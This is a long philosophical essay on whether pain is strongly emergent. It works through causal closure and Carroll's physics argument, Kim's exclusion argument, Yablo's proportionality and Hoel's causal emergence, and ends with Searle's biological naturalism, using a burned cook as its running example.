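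*Causal Stance* (2026) raises a more basic difficulty, arguing that "physical causal closure" is undefined in the language of physics. Physicists' equations relate the state of the world at one time to its state at another, but they don't specify what would change if somebody intervened. We can, however, restate closure without the word "cause", as the claim that the physical state of the world at one time, together with the laws that hold in simple physical systems, fixes its later physical states or their chances. A strong emergentist who believes in new powers denies this claim.

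### "Not a scintilla of evidence"

In 1992, Brian McLaughlin, the historian of the British emergentists, found nothing incoherent in their view. Newton's second law relates the total force on a body to its acceleration without specifying how many forces there are, and Schrödinger's equation similarly takes whatever energies there are as its input. A force that arises only in certain arrangements of matter would therefore add to the input without changing either equation. But he saw "not a scintilla of evidence" that any such force exists.

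Wilson answers that we know what the evidence would look like, because physicists have found something similar before. When certain atomic nuclei decayed, energy seemed to go missing, and physicists eventually explained these decays with a new basic force, the weak interaction. Since a nucleus has parts, Wilson thinks physicists cannot object in principle to basic interactions that appear in complex things. Her example is a good model of how to look for such an interaction, but it is less convincing as a precedent. An emergentist needs a force that acts only in certain wholes, and the weak interaction also causes the decay of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron with no known parts.

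Wilson also thinks McLaughlin overstates his case, because she sees good reason to regard free will as strongly emergent. When people choose between options, it seems to them that earlier events do not determine the choice. But the cook cannot tell by introspection whether the cells that move her arm are departing from the laws of physics. Benjamin Libet's experiments, in which brain activity began before people reported deciding to move, do not settle the question either. Critics point out that the experiments never identified anything that determined the choice. McLaughlin (2024) critically examines Wilson's defence of free will in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*.

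### The physics of everyday energies

Others argue that physicists already know enough to rule out new forces in the brain. In *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics* (2021), Carroll bases his argument on the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity where gravity is weak. The Core Theory is a quantum field theory, so it treats electrons and other particles as states of fields that spread through space.

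Carroll does not think the Core Theory is the final truth, since it does not cover dark matter or the Big Bang. But a theory of this kind is valid up to a limit on how much energy particles exchange when they interact. Experiments have confirmed the Core Theory for exchanges of up to about 10¹¹ electron volts, while the chemical reactions in a living body involve less than 10² electron volts. He argues that physicists would long ago have found any other field strong enough to affect the cook's neurons.

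A strong emergentist will object that experimenters usually collide a few particles at a time, while a brain contains about 10²⁷. Carroll replies that the number of particles makes no difference because the theory is local. A field's behaviour at a point depends only on the fields at that point and how they are changing there, so an electron obeys the same equation in a rock as in a brain. He adds that the brain is not crowded by the standards of particle physics. If its volume is divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres, there are about 10³² cubes, and only about one particle for every 100,000 of them.

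Carroll concludes that strong emergence and this kind of theory are "entirely incompatible". An emergentist must say that the equations stop being accurate once matter reaches a certain size or complexity, and must give up exact locality. But he concedes that laws which take effect only in complex collections of particles are "not necessarily ruled out by data we currently have".

This concession matters because most of Carroll's case is that the emergentist's law would be a drastic and unmotivated change to a very successful theory. That is a strong reason to consider the law unlikely, but someone already convinced that the physical facts do not determine whether something hurts has a motive for the change, which Carroll lacks. The physicist Don Page, prompted by one of Carroll's books, remarks in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is almost no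 direct evidence either way about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is prepared to consider physics in which signals inside a conscious being travel faster than light.

Ellis (2020) raises a different objection in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*. Physicists establish a theory of particles through experiments, which require people and institutions to act on the particles from outside. Ellis argues that the theory's success therefore does not show that the level of particles is causally closed. The particles in the apparatus are indeed not an isolated system, but the experimenters also consist of particles, and Carroll claims that the same equations cover all of them together.

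Recent papers have not brought the two sides closer. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) argues that when scientists speak of emergence they almost always mean the weak kind, and warns that strong emergence might violate causal closure or locality. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) reports that Ellis and the physicist Barbara Drossel think the behaviour of solids and other condensed matter supports strong emergence. If they are right, there is already evidence for strong emergence outside the brain.

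### Molecules, entangled particles and patchwork laws

Chemistry is the oldest of these other areas of dispute. The physicist Paul Dirac said in 1929 that the laws needed for all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was solving the equations. The philosopher Robin Hendry, building on work by R. G. Woolley and Hans Primas, has argued since the 1990s that Dirac's claim may be wrong about the shapes of molecules.

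His main evidence comes from isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. Ethanol, the alcohol in the cook's wine, has two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. So does dimethyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature. The basic quantum equation for these nine nuclei and 26 electrons is the same for both substances. Chemists usually avoid this problem by assuming where the nuclei are and then calculating what the electrons do. Hendry concludes that the quantum-mechanical parts may not wholly determine a molecule's structure.

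One answer is that an equation can have many solutions. The same law of gravity allows circular orbits and long, thin ones, and nobody thinks the shape of an orbit is strongly emergent, because a planet's starting position and speed determine it. Perhaps the earlier physical state of the atoms similarly determines which isomer forms. But the exact solutions with a definite energy do not have the lopsided shapes that chemists attribute to molecules, a difficulty that goes back to Woolley. Eric Scerri suggests that a molecule's interaction with its surroundings helps give it a shape. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the details of his proposal depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics that includes a real "collapse" when a system interacts or someone measures it, and that not all physicists accept this. The entry describes the dispute as unresolved.

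Even if Hendry is right, molecular shape would not be emergent in the way that Chalmers thinks consciousness is. Someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could work out which molecules there were, though she might be unable to predict the atoms' positions from earlier ones. Hendry's molecules would therefore have emergent behaviour but not an emergent quality. They would still help the case for emergentism about pain, because closure would fail somewhere and the cook's pain would not be the only exception in an otherwise unified science.

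David Yates has a simpler chemical example, the bent shape of a water molecule. This shape makes one side of the molecule slightly positive and the other slightly negative, so the molecule lines up in an electric field. Yates argues that the shape gives the molecule powers that its atoms do not supply. Wilson replies that an explanation may have to refer to the shape even if the shape adds no power of its own. This seems right, since Yates accepts that the positions of the atoms determine the shape.

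Quantum entanglement gives better evidence that wholes can have features that their parts don't determine. Electrons have a property called spin, and a measurement of it along any direction gives one of two results, "up" or "down". Two electrons can share either of these states:

A = (↑↓ − ↓↑) / √2

B = (↑↓ + ↓↑) / √2

In both states, measuring one electron in any direction gives either result with equal probability, so no measurement on one electron could distinguish A from B. But measuring both electrons sideways always gives opposite results in state A and matching results in state B, so the pairs differ even though there is no difference between their electrons considered separately.

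This is a failure of supervenience, but it is not strong emergence on the new-powers account. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that entanglement affects only the values of a feature that the electrons already have. The pair gains no new kind of feature comparable to mass or charge. The basic equations of quantum mechanics also predict entanglement, so a physicalist can accept it by taking the physical facts to include the states of whole systems. Entanglement does weaken one argument against strong emergence, which takes it as obvious that the parts of a thing must fix all its features. That assumption is false of entangled electrons, so we should be less sure that it holds for brains.

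Nancy Cartwright questions the evidence for closure as a whole. She argues that basic physical laws are known to hold only in carefully arranged conditions, where physicists use barriers and shielding to keep out other influences. Success there gives little reason to think the same laws alone govern everything outside the laboratory. On her view the sciences form a patchwork: each set of laws covers its own area, and no area is the foundation of the rest.

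Cartwright's point also applies to physiology, because an experimenter who removes a nerve cell from a body to study it also removes any effect the rest of the body might have on it. Carroll would reply that the Core Theory makes a definite prediction for every arrangement of particles, including unshielded ones, and that anyone who rejects the prediction should say what happens instead. Her argument is a reason to be less confident in closure, but it isn't evidence for any particular new power. Such evidence would require finding a case where the physical prediction fails.

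### What a neuron would have to do

The cook's nerve cells are an obvious place to look. The inside of a neuron has a different voltage from the outside, and the neuron fires when the difference reaches a certain level. The voltage V changes as charged atoms flow across the membrane. In a simple model,

C · dV/dt = I_in − I_out + I_new

Here C measures how much charge the membrane can store, I_in is the current caused by other cells, and I_out is the current that known physical forces drive out through the cell's own channels. I_new is any current left after physiologists have accounted for the rest. Physicalists expect I_new to be zero, within the limits of measurement.

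Suppose that I_new is not zero in some of the cook's neurons while her hand hurts. That alone would show very little, because the cause might be an unknown chemical or the electric field of neighbouring cells. Experimenters would have to compare these neurons with the same cells while she was under anaesthetic, and with similar cells in a dish, matching the physical conditions around each cell as closely as possible. Evidence for strong emergence would be a current that appeared only when the whole brain was in the state that goes with pain, and that varied regularly with that state. Because channels open and close partly by chance, experimenters would need to find a consistent shift over many trials in how often the channels opened.

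Carroll describes changes in basic physics that could produce such a shift. The mass or charge of an electron might depend on the brain around it. Atoms in a brain that is in pain would then absorb light at slightly different frequencies, which physicists might be able to measure directly. Changing the masses would also violate the conservation of energy and momentum, unless something else made up the difference. Alternatively, the brain might alter the rule that gives the probabilities of quantum measurements. Under the standard rule, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of a number called its amplitude. Carroll considers a rule in which the probability also depends on something mental. Chalmers considers quantum measurement the most likely place for emergent behaviour, because on some interpretations measurement happens only in certain large-scale conditions.

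A strong emergentist could always say that the effect was too small for present instruments to detect, but this would become less convincing with each more precise experiment that found nothing. A failure to find I_new would be no evidence against the view that only qualities emerge, because on that view the cook's cells do just what physicists predict. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena*, hope for a testable theory in which consciousness explains physical events.

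Finding I_new would show that matter arranged like the cook's brain does something that the physics of simpler systems does not predict. But the hurt and the arrangement would always occur together, so the experiment could not show whether the hurt caused this behavior or the arrangement did so alone.

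## Whether emergent experience can cause anything

When the cook touches the stove and cries out, most people would say that she cried out because it hurt. Even finding an unexplained current in her neurons could not confirm this. Some philosophers also object in principle, arguing that the physical events in her brain are enough to produce the cry, so a hurt distinct from everything physical would not be needed.

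### Pepper's dilemma

The American philosopher Stephen Pepper raised the problem in 1926, a year after Broad's book appeared. *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* (Kim, 2009) quotes his description of emergentism, which holds that existence has levels with different degrees of integration, that each level has further distinguishing marks, and that nobody can deduce the marks of a higher level from those of a lower one. Pepper asked how a scientist could write a law about such marks.

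Suppose that four physical quantities, q, r, s and t, describe the cells in the cook's brain, and that a physical law connects them:

f₁(q, r, s, t) = 0

An emergentist now adds two new quantities, a and b, say the strength of the hurt and its unpleasantness, and claims that they make a difference to the cells. Pepper saw two possibilities:

- The new quantities depend on the physical ones by some rule, such as a = g(q, r) and b = h(s, t). We can then replace a and b wherever they occur, and the emergent law becomes a law about the old quantities, f₂(q, r, s, t) = 0. Pepper held that f₁ and f₂ can't both be right about the same four quantities. If f₂ is right, it was the physical law all along, and nothing has emerged.
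- The new quantities do not depend on the physical ones by any rule. Pepper concluded that they would then make no difference to anything that happens.

Pepper concluded that an emergent property either has no effects or is already part of the physical account. Swartz (1975), in *Emergence and materialist theories of sentience*, found a slip in Pepper's algebra. Pepper made both new quantities depend on r and s alone, so q and t drop out of f₂, and the two laws no longer describe the same thing. Meehl and Sellars corrected this without comment when they restated the argument.

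Their own answer was that f₁ may hold for some values of the quantities and f₂ for others. The law f₁ fits perfectly in a stone or a glass of salt water, where q, r, s and t never take the values they have in a working brain. In a working brain, f₂ holds instead. Both laws can be exact, and the boundary between the two ranges of values can be sharp.

Swartz illustrates this with how substances freeze and boil. Below about 611 pascals, less than a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, ice turns straight into vapour. Scientists in a world that cold, with pressure that low, could measure the temperature at which this happens at each pressure and fit a good curve. They would have no reason to suspect that liquids exist, and their curve would fail if they raised the pressure far enough. Swartz answers the objection that such a curve was never an adequate law by arguing that requiring a law to cover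 every possible value is arbitrary, because scientists also care about simplicity and closeness of fit.

The answer defeats Pepper's argument that emergent laws are impossible but, as Swartz notes, does not show that there are any. His example also shows that the algebra settles little, since physicists can explain liquidity by the forces between molecules, and nobody thinks it is anything over and above the molecules.

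Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of Pepper's paper, accuses Pepper of assuming what he set out to prove, and points out that physicists now regularly add new quantities for large-scale order. For example, the magnetic directions of the atoms in iron are jumbled when it is hot and line up when it cools. Physicists describe this change with an "order parameter" that runs from 0 for complete disorder to 1 for complete order. But they calculate it from the directions of the atoms, so it falls under Pepper's first possibility and doesn't undermine his argument. A strongly emergent pain would have to be more than a useful summary of the cells.

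Meehl and Sellars thought it could be, since the rule a = g(q, r) may be a law and not a definition. They are right, but part of Pepper's worry remains. If physicists can write f₂ without mentioning pain, it is hard to see what shows that the pain makes a difference beyond that made by the arrangement of cells.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into the exclusion argument, which he directed at non-reductive physicalists as well as emergentists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emergent properties gives it five premises. Applied to the cook, they are:

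1. *Dependence.* She hurts only if she has some suitable physical state at the time, such as the firing, and by law anyone in that state hurts.
2. *Reality.* The hurt is real.
3. *Efficacy.* The hurt has effects, including her cry.
4. *Distinctness.* The hurt is not the firing.
5. *Closure.* Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

The cry consists of muscles contracting in her chest and throat, so it is a physical effect. By premise 3, the hurt caused it. By premise 5, something physical caused it too, and the obvious candidate is the firing. By premise 4, these are two different causes. The cry is therefore overdetermined, meaning it has two causes, each of which was enough by itself. This sometimes happens, as when two people independently throw rocks at a window and both rocks strike at the same instant. But it would be extraordinary if it happened every time anybody cried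 out in pain.

Limiting the pain's effects to other mental states does not avoid the exclusion argument. Suppose the pain makes the cook worry about her next shift. Her worry depends on its own brain state, and once that state occurs she is bound to worry, whatever came before. So the pain can cause the worry only by causing the brain state. Kim (1999), in *Making Sense of Emergence*, compares this to sculpture, where the sculptor can make a block of marble beautiful only by giving it a certain shape and texture. If Kim is right, every mental cause has to act on the brain, and the exclusion argument applies again.

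Kim thinks the firing, the hurt and the cry don't form a chain in which each causes the next, because the hurt occurs together with the firing that sustains it, and he doesn't regard this relation as causal.

Kim accepts that larger things can affect smaller ones. A one-kilogram vase dropped from a window scatters the molecules of the pavement, though no single molecule of the vase has a mass of one kilogram. Roger Sperry, the neuroscientist who debated Bunge, compared the mind to a wheel that carries its own atoms along as it rolls downhill. Kim accepts this too, as long as the wheel's motion now affects where its atoms are a moment later. He thinks it makes no sense for a whole to act on its parts at the same instant that they give it the power to act. The cook's pain only has to affect what happens later, so this objection doesn't rule it out. The difficulty is that the firing seems to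 do everything the pain is supposed to do.

Since the premises lead to an incredible conclusion, one can ask which of them each position gives up:

| Position | Premise it gives up | What made the cook cry out |
|---|---|---|
| Reductive physicalism | Distinctness | The hurt, which is the firing |
| Eliminativism | Reality | The firing, since there is no hurt |
| Epiphenomenalism | Efficacy | The firing, which also produces the hurt |
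| Substance dualism | Dependence | Her mind, acting on her brain |
| Most strong emergentism | Closure | The hurt, which adds to the physical causes |
| Non-reductive physicalism | None | The hurt and the firing, without rivalry |

Giving up dependence does not avoid the argument about the cry, which uses only the other four premises. A substance dualist who accepts closure still has two causes for every cry, so dualists who think the mind moves the body have to give up closure as well.

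Kim identifies mental states with physical ones wherever he can. On his account, biologists reduced the gene by defining it as whatever passes on traits from parents to offspring, discovering that DNA does this, and explaining how. We could reduce thirst in the same way if it is whatever makes people look for a drink. A person's thirst on any given occasion would then have exactly the causal powers of the neural firing that plays this role, and Kim sees no point in counting them as two things. He doubts this would work for the felt quality of pain, because he thinks defining the feeling by its causes and effects eliminates it as the intrinsic quality it seems to be. His argument therefore preserves the causal powers of thirst but leaves it in doubt whether the felt quality of pain causes anything.

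### Davidson and the soprano

Non-reductive physicalists have to show that the conclusion does not follow or that it is harmless. Donald Davidson proposed the oldest of these replies in 1970, before Kim's argument existed. His reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, as the hurt causes the cry.
2. When one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description.
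3. There are no strict laws about mental events described in mental terms.
4. So a strict law must cover the hurt under a physical description, which means that the hurt is a physical event.

This identity holds between tokens. The cook's pain this evening is a neural firing, though pain as a type is not any type of firing. The pain and the firing are one event, so the cry has only one cause and causal closure is preserved. Papineau thinks Davidson tacitly relied on closure, because otherwise a purely mental cause might have moved the muscles without falling under any physical law.

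Many critics reply that it matters which features of an event cause its effects. Fred Dretske imagined a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The glass would have shattered whatever her words meant. Similarly, the event in the cook's brain may be both a firing and a pain, but make her cry out only because it is a firing. Davidson thought that events cause other events however we describe them, and that it is a mistake to ask which of their features is responsible. This is hard to accept in the soprano's case, where the glass clearly shattered because of the pitch.

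David Robb and Douglas Ehring tried to improve on Davidson by applying the identity to features. They treat a feature as a particular item, called a trope, so the whiteness of one sheet of paper is a different trope from the whiteness of another. If this evening's hurt and this evening's firing are a single trope, the question of which one moved the cook's throat doesn't arise. The types remain distinct because each is a different collection of tropes. But the single trope now has to be both a pattern of voltages and a feeling. Unless someone can explain why the same item should be both, Robb and Ehring face the difficulty Smart faced about brain processes with painful qualities.

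### One power or two causes

Shoemaker and Wilson's account of realisation offers another way to avoid positing two separate causes. If thirst has some of the powers of the firing that realises it, the power that moves the cook's hand to the glass belongs to both. Only one power operates, unlike with the two rocks, which struck the window with separate forces.

An opponent can ask why we should count thirst as a cause when the firing already has every power involved. *Can determinable properties earn their keep?* asks whether the account inevitably leads to a bad kind of overdetermination, and argues that making progress on this question requires looking seriously at what causation is. That seems right. If causing is the exercise of a power, then there is one exercise here, and it is natural to count everything that has the power as a cause. But if a cause must contribute something of its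 own, thirst is not a cause, since it adds nothing to what the firing contributes.

Karen Bennett argued in 2003 that some overdetermination is harmless, and suggested a test for the harmful sort. An effect has two rival causes only if two things are true, and not trivially so:

- If the first cause had occurred without the second, the effect would still have occurred.
- If the second had occurred without the first, the effect would still have occurred.

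The rocks pass both parts, since either would have broken the window without the other. But if physicalism is true, the firing could not have occurred without the hurt under any laws, so the first statement describes an impossible situation. It is true only in the empty sense in which any conditional with an impossible "if" clause is true. The firing and the hurt are therefore not competing causes. Papineau distinguishes strong overdetermination, by two metaphysically independent causes, from weak overdetermination, by a physical cause and something that the physical cause already guarantees.

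This is probably the best reply for a physicalist, but it does not help a dualist. If zombies are possible, the firing could have occurred without the hurt, and by closure the cook would still have cried out. That would make the hurt and the firing much more like the two rocks. So whether pain can be a harmless second cause depends on whether the physical facts fix it, which is the same question that arose about weak emergence. A non-reductive physicalist has to explain why the firing guarantees the hurt in order to explain why the two don't compete as causes.

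A few philosophers hold that conscious and physical causes are independent and that each is sufficient for the effect. Papineau cites D. H. Mellor and Thomas Kroedel for this view but finds it unattractive, because we know of no other effects in nature that always have two independent causes.

### The pigeon that pecks at red

The replies so far treat both the pain and the neural firing as causes. Stephen Yablo suggested in 1992 that the pain is sometimes the better candidate. He imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red and nothing else. When it is shown a crimson tile, it pecks. The tile's being crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at a scarlet tile. Yablo concluded that causes should be proportional to their effects, meaning specific enough to produce them and no more specific. By this standard, the tile's being red caused the peck. If the pigeon had pecked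 only at crimson, the tile's being crimson would have been the cause.

Papineau's example is a man who waves his arm because he wants a taxi. He would still have waved if his desire had involved a slightly different brain state, but not if he had lacked the desire. The desire is therefore proportional to the wave, while the particular brain state, specified cell by cell, is too specific. Similarly, the cook would still have cried out if a few thousand of her neurons had fired differently but her hand had hurt just as much.

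Christian List and Peter Menzies made this more exact by requiring a cause to make a difference, meaning that the effect would occur if the cause did and would not occur if the cause did not. The hurt meets both conditions. The exact pattern of firing fails the second, because without it, a very similar one would probably have occurred and the cook would still have cried out. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) replaces their version with one closer to Yablo's, which it says solves two problems with theirs and still lets the special sciences have causes of their own.

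Proportionality fits how scientists talk. An epidemiologist says that a virus caused an outbreak and does not list its atoms. But there are objections to using it for pain:

- Yablo thought that a brain state is a specific way of being in pain, as crimson is a specific way of being red. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that the relation fails three conditions that any such pair must meet. One is that specific versions of the same feature exclude each other. Nothing can be crimson and scarlet all over, but it is not obvious why one creature could not have two of the brain states that realise pain at the same time.
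- Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, argues that mental causes can also be too specific. A case of this sort might be a cook who cries out from a throbbing burn at the tip of her left thumb, when any sharp pain would have had the same result. The exact feeling is not proportional to the cry, yet few people would deny that it caused the cry. Tiehen blames the assumption that mental states and their physical realisers compete, and prefers accounts such as Bennett's on which they don't.
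- A dualist can use the same test. If a law of nature ties the hurt to the firing, then a cook without the hurt would most likely have been a cook without the firing, and she would not have cried out. The hurt therefore makes a difference even if it is non-physical.

Papineau warns physicalists that they may undermine their own main argument if they say that the desire, instead of the brain state, caused the man's arm to rise. That argument starts from closure, the principle that physical effects always have physical causes, and concludes that mental causes must be physical too. But if the desire caused the movement and the brain state did not, then a physical effect had a mental cause and no physical one, and closure is false.

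He also suggests that physicalists can repair the argument by relying on the version of closure that does not mention causes, only what earlier physical states and the laws fix. Proportionality does not threaten that version. An independent mental cause would then fix what those states and laws had already fixed, which is strong overdetermination again. The repair saves the argument for physicalism. It also means that the debate about which event to call the "cause" does not affect the main issue of whether the physical facts leave anything open.

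### Hoel's measure

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to replace judgements about proportionality with a calculation. In 2013, he, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that a large-scale description of a system can have more causal power than a small-scale description of the same system. They called this causal emergence.

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves at random to one of those three. From state 4 it stays where it is. The rows of the table are the present state and the columns are the next state:

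```
        1     2     3     4
1      1/3   1/3   1/3    0
2      1/3   1/3   1/3    0
3      1/3   1/3   1/3    0
4       0     0     0     1
```

Suppose an experimenter intervenes on the system, putting it into each of its states equally often. Hoel's measure, effective information, is how much knowing the state she chose reduces our uncertainty about the next one.

Uncertainty is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Each state comes up next a quarter of the time, so without knowing her choice we have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. If she chose state 4, we have none left. If she chose 1, 2 or 3, there are three equally likely outcomes and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The average is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.19 bits, so

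effective information = 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits

We can now group states 1, 2 and 3 as A and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. If the experimenter chooses A and B equally often, we begin with 1 bit of uncertainty and her choice removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. The grouped description has more effective information despite having fewer states, because it leaves out the random movement within A.

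Critics object that the large scale did better only because the experimenter sampled the small scale badly. In the grouped case, she chose B half of the time, so she put the system into state 4 half of the time and into each of the others a sixth of the time. If we intervene on the four original states in those proportions, our uncertainty about the next state is about 1.79 bits, and about 0.79 bits remain on average once we know which state was chosen. The difference is 1 bit, the same as for the grouped description. Hoel's defenders can reply that equal weighting is the natural way to avoid favouring any state, but what counts as equal depends on how we have divided up the states.

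The small-scale table also determines everything that happens. We can work out from it that A leads to A, but we can't work out from the grouped table how often the system visits state 2. Causal emergence in this sense is weak emergence, and it is a good illustration of why a coarse description can be more useful than a detailed one.

In 2025 Hoel revised the theory so that, instead of looking for a single winning scale, it divides a system's causal workings among its scales and measures what each adds to the others. This suits brains better, since cells, circuits and whole regions may all matter. But such a measure is calculated from a table of transitions, and a zombie's brain would have the same table as the cook's. If grouping the cook's patterns of firing into "hurting" and "not hurting" raises the number for her, it does so equally for the zombie. The calculation can support the claim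 that neuroscientists should describe her brain at a certain scale, but it can't show that the feeling contributes anything.

### Giving up closure

Strong emergentists who believe in new powers seem to have the simplest way out. If closure is false, some of what happens in the cook's throat has no sufficient physical cause until we add the hurt, and the hurt and the firing are partners. Papineau observes that few philosophers now defend a view of this kind about consciousness. It also needs some care, because the version of the exclusion argument that Kim published in 1999 has a form that doesn't mention closure:

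1. By law, the firing is sufficient for the hurt.
2. By law, the hurt is sufficient for the cry.
3. So, by law, the firing is sufficient for the cry.
4. If being sufficient by law is enough to be a cause, the firing caused the cry, and the hurt seems unnecessary.

An emergentist who accepts dependence has to accept steps 1 to 3. The cry then has a sufficient physical cause, so she can't simply say that closure is false. She should say that the firing is sufficient only because of the extra law about brains that hurt, not by the laws that hold in simpler systems, and that it causes the cry through the hurt. Baysan and Wilson's distinction between direct and indirect powers is meant for this purpose. Similarly, pressing a doorbell is sufficient for the ring, but the current in the wire is still needed.

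The doorbell is a good comparison only if the pain comes after the neural firing, as the current comes after the press. O'Connor and Wong think it does, since they hold that small-scale features cause the pain over time. They can reject Kim's claim that the firing doesn't cause the pain, and treat the pain as a middle link in a causal chain. Emergentists such as Wilson, who think the pain depends on the firing at the same moment, can't use the comparison so easily.

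That still leaves the question of whether the cells respond to the hurt or directly to the arrangement. An emergentist might propose these two laws:

firing → hurt, and hurt → unusual current

A sceptic can propose these instead:

firing → hurt, and firing → unusual current

Both pairs of laws predict the same measurements. The sceptic can't claim that his account is simpler, because he also needs a law to explain why the cook hurts. The emergentist's account has the advantage of agreeing with what people ordinarily believe about pain. This is not strong evidence, but the sceptic has none on the other side. But if nobody ever finds an unusual current, the emergentist's second law has nothing to explain.

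### If pain does nothing

Someone who thinks that the physical facts do not fix the hurt, and that closure is true, may conclude that the hurt has no effects. This view, epiphenomenalism, is the form of strong emergence in which only qualities are new. The firing produces both the cry and the hurt, and the hurt produces nothing, much as a locomotive's whistle accompanies the work of the engine without helping to pull the train. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Jackson (in 1982), Chalmers and Kim among philosophers who have expressed sympathy for the view.

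Emergentists of the 1920s despised the idea that experience causes nothing. In a passage that Kim quotes, Alexander mocked it for making the mind an idle nobleman, with "no purpose to serve", who lives off the work of his inferiors. This complaint is less decisive than it sounds, because not everything in nature has to do something. Papineau argues more persuasively that every other effect we know of has effects of its own, so an effect that causes nothing would be a very odd exception, and we would need good reason to believe in it.

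Some objections to epiphenomenalism depend on which mental states it covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental causation, if deliberations and decisions do not cause behaviour, a person is "scarcely more than a passive observer" of her body, and it makes little sense to hold her responsible for what it does. But an epiphenomenalist about felt qualities can accept that decisions cause behaviour. If a state counts as a decision because of the role it plays, then the cook's decision to run her hand under the tap is a physical state that moves her arm, and we can praise her for thinking quickly even if the feeling itself causes nothing.

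William James raised another problem in 1890 for the view that feelings have no effects. Things that harm us mostly hurt, and things that are good for us are mostly pleasant. If feelings steer behaviour, natural selection can explain why, because animals that enjoyed burning themselves would have left few descendants. If feelings do nothing, burns could have felt delightful while people still snatched their hands away, and the match between feeling and harm looks like luck. Jackson replied to a similar argument with the example of a polar bear's coat. Natural selection favoured a warm coat, which is unavoidably heavy, although the weight does the bear no good. Pain might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes. This explains how a useless feature could evolve, but not why the by-product of being burned should be so unpleasant, unless the law connecting brain processes with feelings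 happens to suit the animal's interests.

The most serious problem with this view is that our talk about pain would not be caused by pain. When the cook says "my hand hurts", on this view neural firing moves the muscles of her lips, and she would have said the same words in the same shaken voice if she had felt no pain. The same is true of what she writes in the accident book, and of her memory of the burn a week later, insofar as that memory is a brain state. If epiphenomenalism is true, even its defenders' experiences have no influence on what they say and write in its defence. We normally trust a witness because what she reports had something to do with her reporting it. Similarly, a thermometer with no connection to the air around it would be useless, even if some law of nature made it always show the correct temperature.

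Chalmers has answered that knowledge of our own experience is a special case. The cook learns that the stove is on from its red light, but she does not learn that she is in pain through a signal of that kind, because having the pain is itself her evidence. This may explain how she can be entitled to believe that she is hurting. It is less help in explaining why she says so, because her zombie twin would say the same sentence with equal conviction, produced in exactly the same way, and be wrong. Chalmers accepts this consequence and thinks it strange but not contradictory. Many philosophers consider it reason enough to look for a mistake in the arguments that separated pain from neural firing.

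## Whether strong emergence is dualism under another name

John Searle (1932–2025) thought that the traditional vocabulary makes irreducibility look like dualism. Philosophers since Descartes have used "mental" and "physical" as opposites, so anyone who says that pain is irreducibly mental seems to be saying that it is not physical. Searle held that the cook's pain is both irreducible and an ordinary feature of her brain, and he denied that this made him a dualist.

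Strong emergentists have more difficulty denying that their view is dualism. They hold that the physical facts do not settle whether the cook is in pain, so unless "physical" has an unusually broad meaning, strong emergentism about pain is a kind of property dualism. It is less clear that this is a reason to reject strong emergentism, or that an emergentist can add new properties without also adding a non-physical mind that has them.

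### Biological naturalism

Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, reduced his view, biological naturalism, to two claims: processes in the brain cause conscious states, and these states are higher-level features of the brain. A brain can be conscious without consciousness being a separate substance, just as water can be liquid without liquidity being one. Experience is "not like some fluid squirted out by the brain". According to Closer to Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism*, he chose "biological" because neuronal processes produce experience, and "naturalism" because experience is part of nature, as digestion and photosynthesis are.

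Searle thought that experience differs from digestion in having a "first-person ontology", meaning it exists only when some person or animal has it. A mountain would still exist if there were no living things, but a pain can't exist unless someone feels it. He concluded that nobody can reduce pain to something that exists whether or not anyone feels it. Scientists can still study pain, because whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on the investigator's attitudes, even though the pain exists only when that person feels it.

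Searle (2008), in *Why I am not a property dualist*, a paper that first appeared in 2002, admits that his view "looks a lot like property dualism" to many people. The paper, which is also available in Portuguese as *Por que eu não sou um dualista de propriedades* (2014), disagrees with property dualists about three things:

- *Categories.* Property dualists divide reality into the mental and the physical. Searle thought that people can divide the world in as many ways as they like, depending on their interests. He asks whether an election result in Florida is mental or physical, and thinks that the question isn't worth answering.
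- *Reduction.* Property dualists say that because pain is irreducible, it is something over and above the firing. Searle distinguished two kinds of reduction. A feature is causally reducible if lower-level processes cause it and it has no causal powers beyond theirs. It is ontologically reducible if it is nothing but those processes. The solidity of a piston is reducible in both ways, but pain only causally. He thought this difference gave pain no special metaphysical status.
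- *Causation.* Searle accepted causal closure. He argued that the piston's solidity has no causal powers beyond those of its molecules, yet nobody thinks that solidity does nothing, and anyone who does can try making a piston out of butter. He took the same view of pain.

John Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) argues that pain can't be reduced the way heat was. People used to think of heat partly as a feeling. Once physicists understood its causes, they redefined heat as the motion of molecules and treated the feeling as one of its effects on us. We can't do the same with pain, because the feeling is what interests us. On this account, pain is irreducible because of how people form definitions, not because it is separate from the rest of nature.

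### Where the comparison with liquidity fails

Sepetyi (2019), in *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid (Property-Substance) Version of Naturalistic Psychophysical Dualism*, argues that Searle confuses causation with constitution. A match causes a fire that is distinct from it, but the liquidity of water is just its molecules staying close together while sliding past one another. Someone who knew how all the molecules moved could work out that the water would pour. Liquidity is therefore weakly emergent, and a physicalist can accept everything that Searle's comparison of consciousness to liquidity supports.

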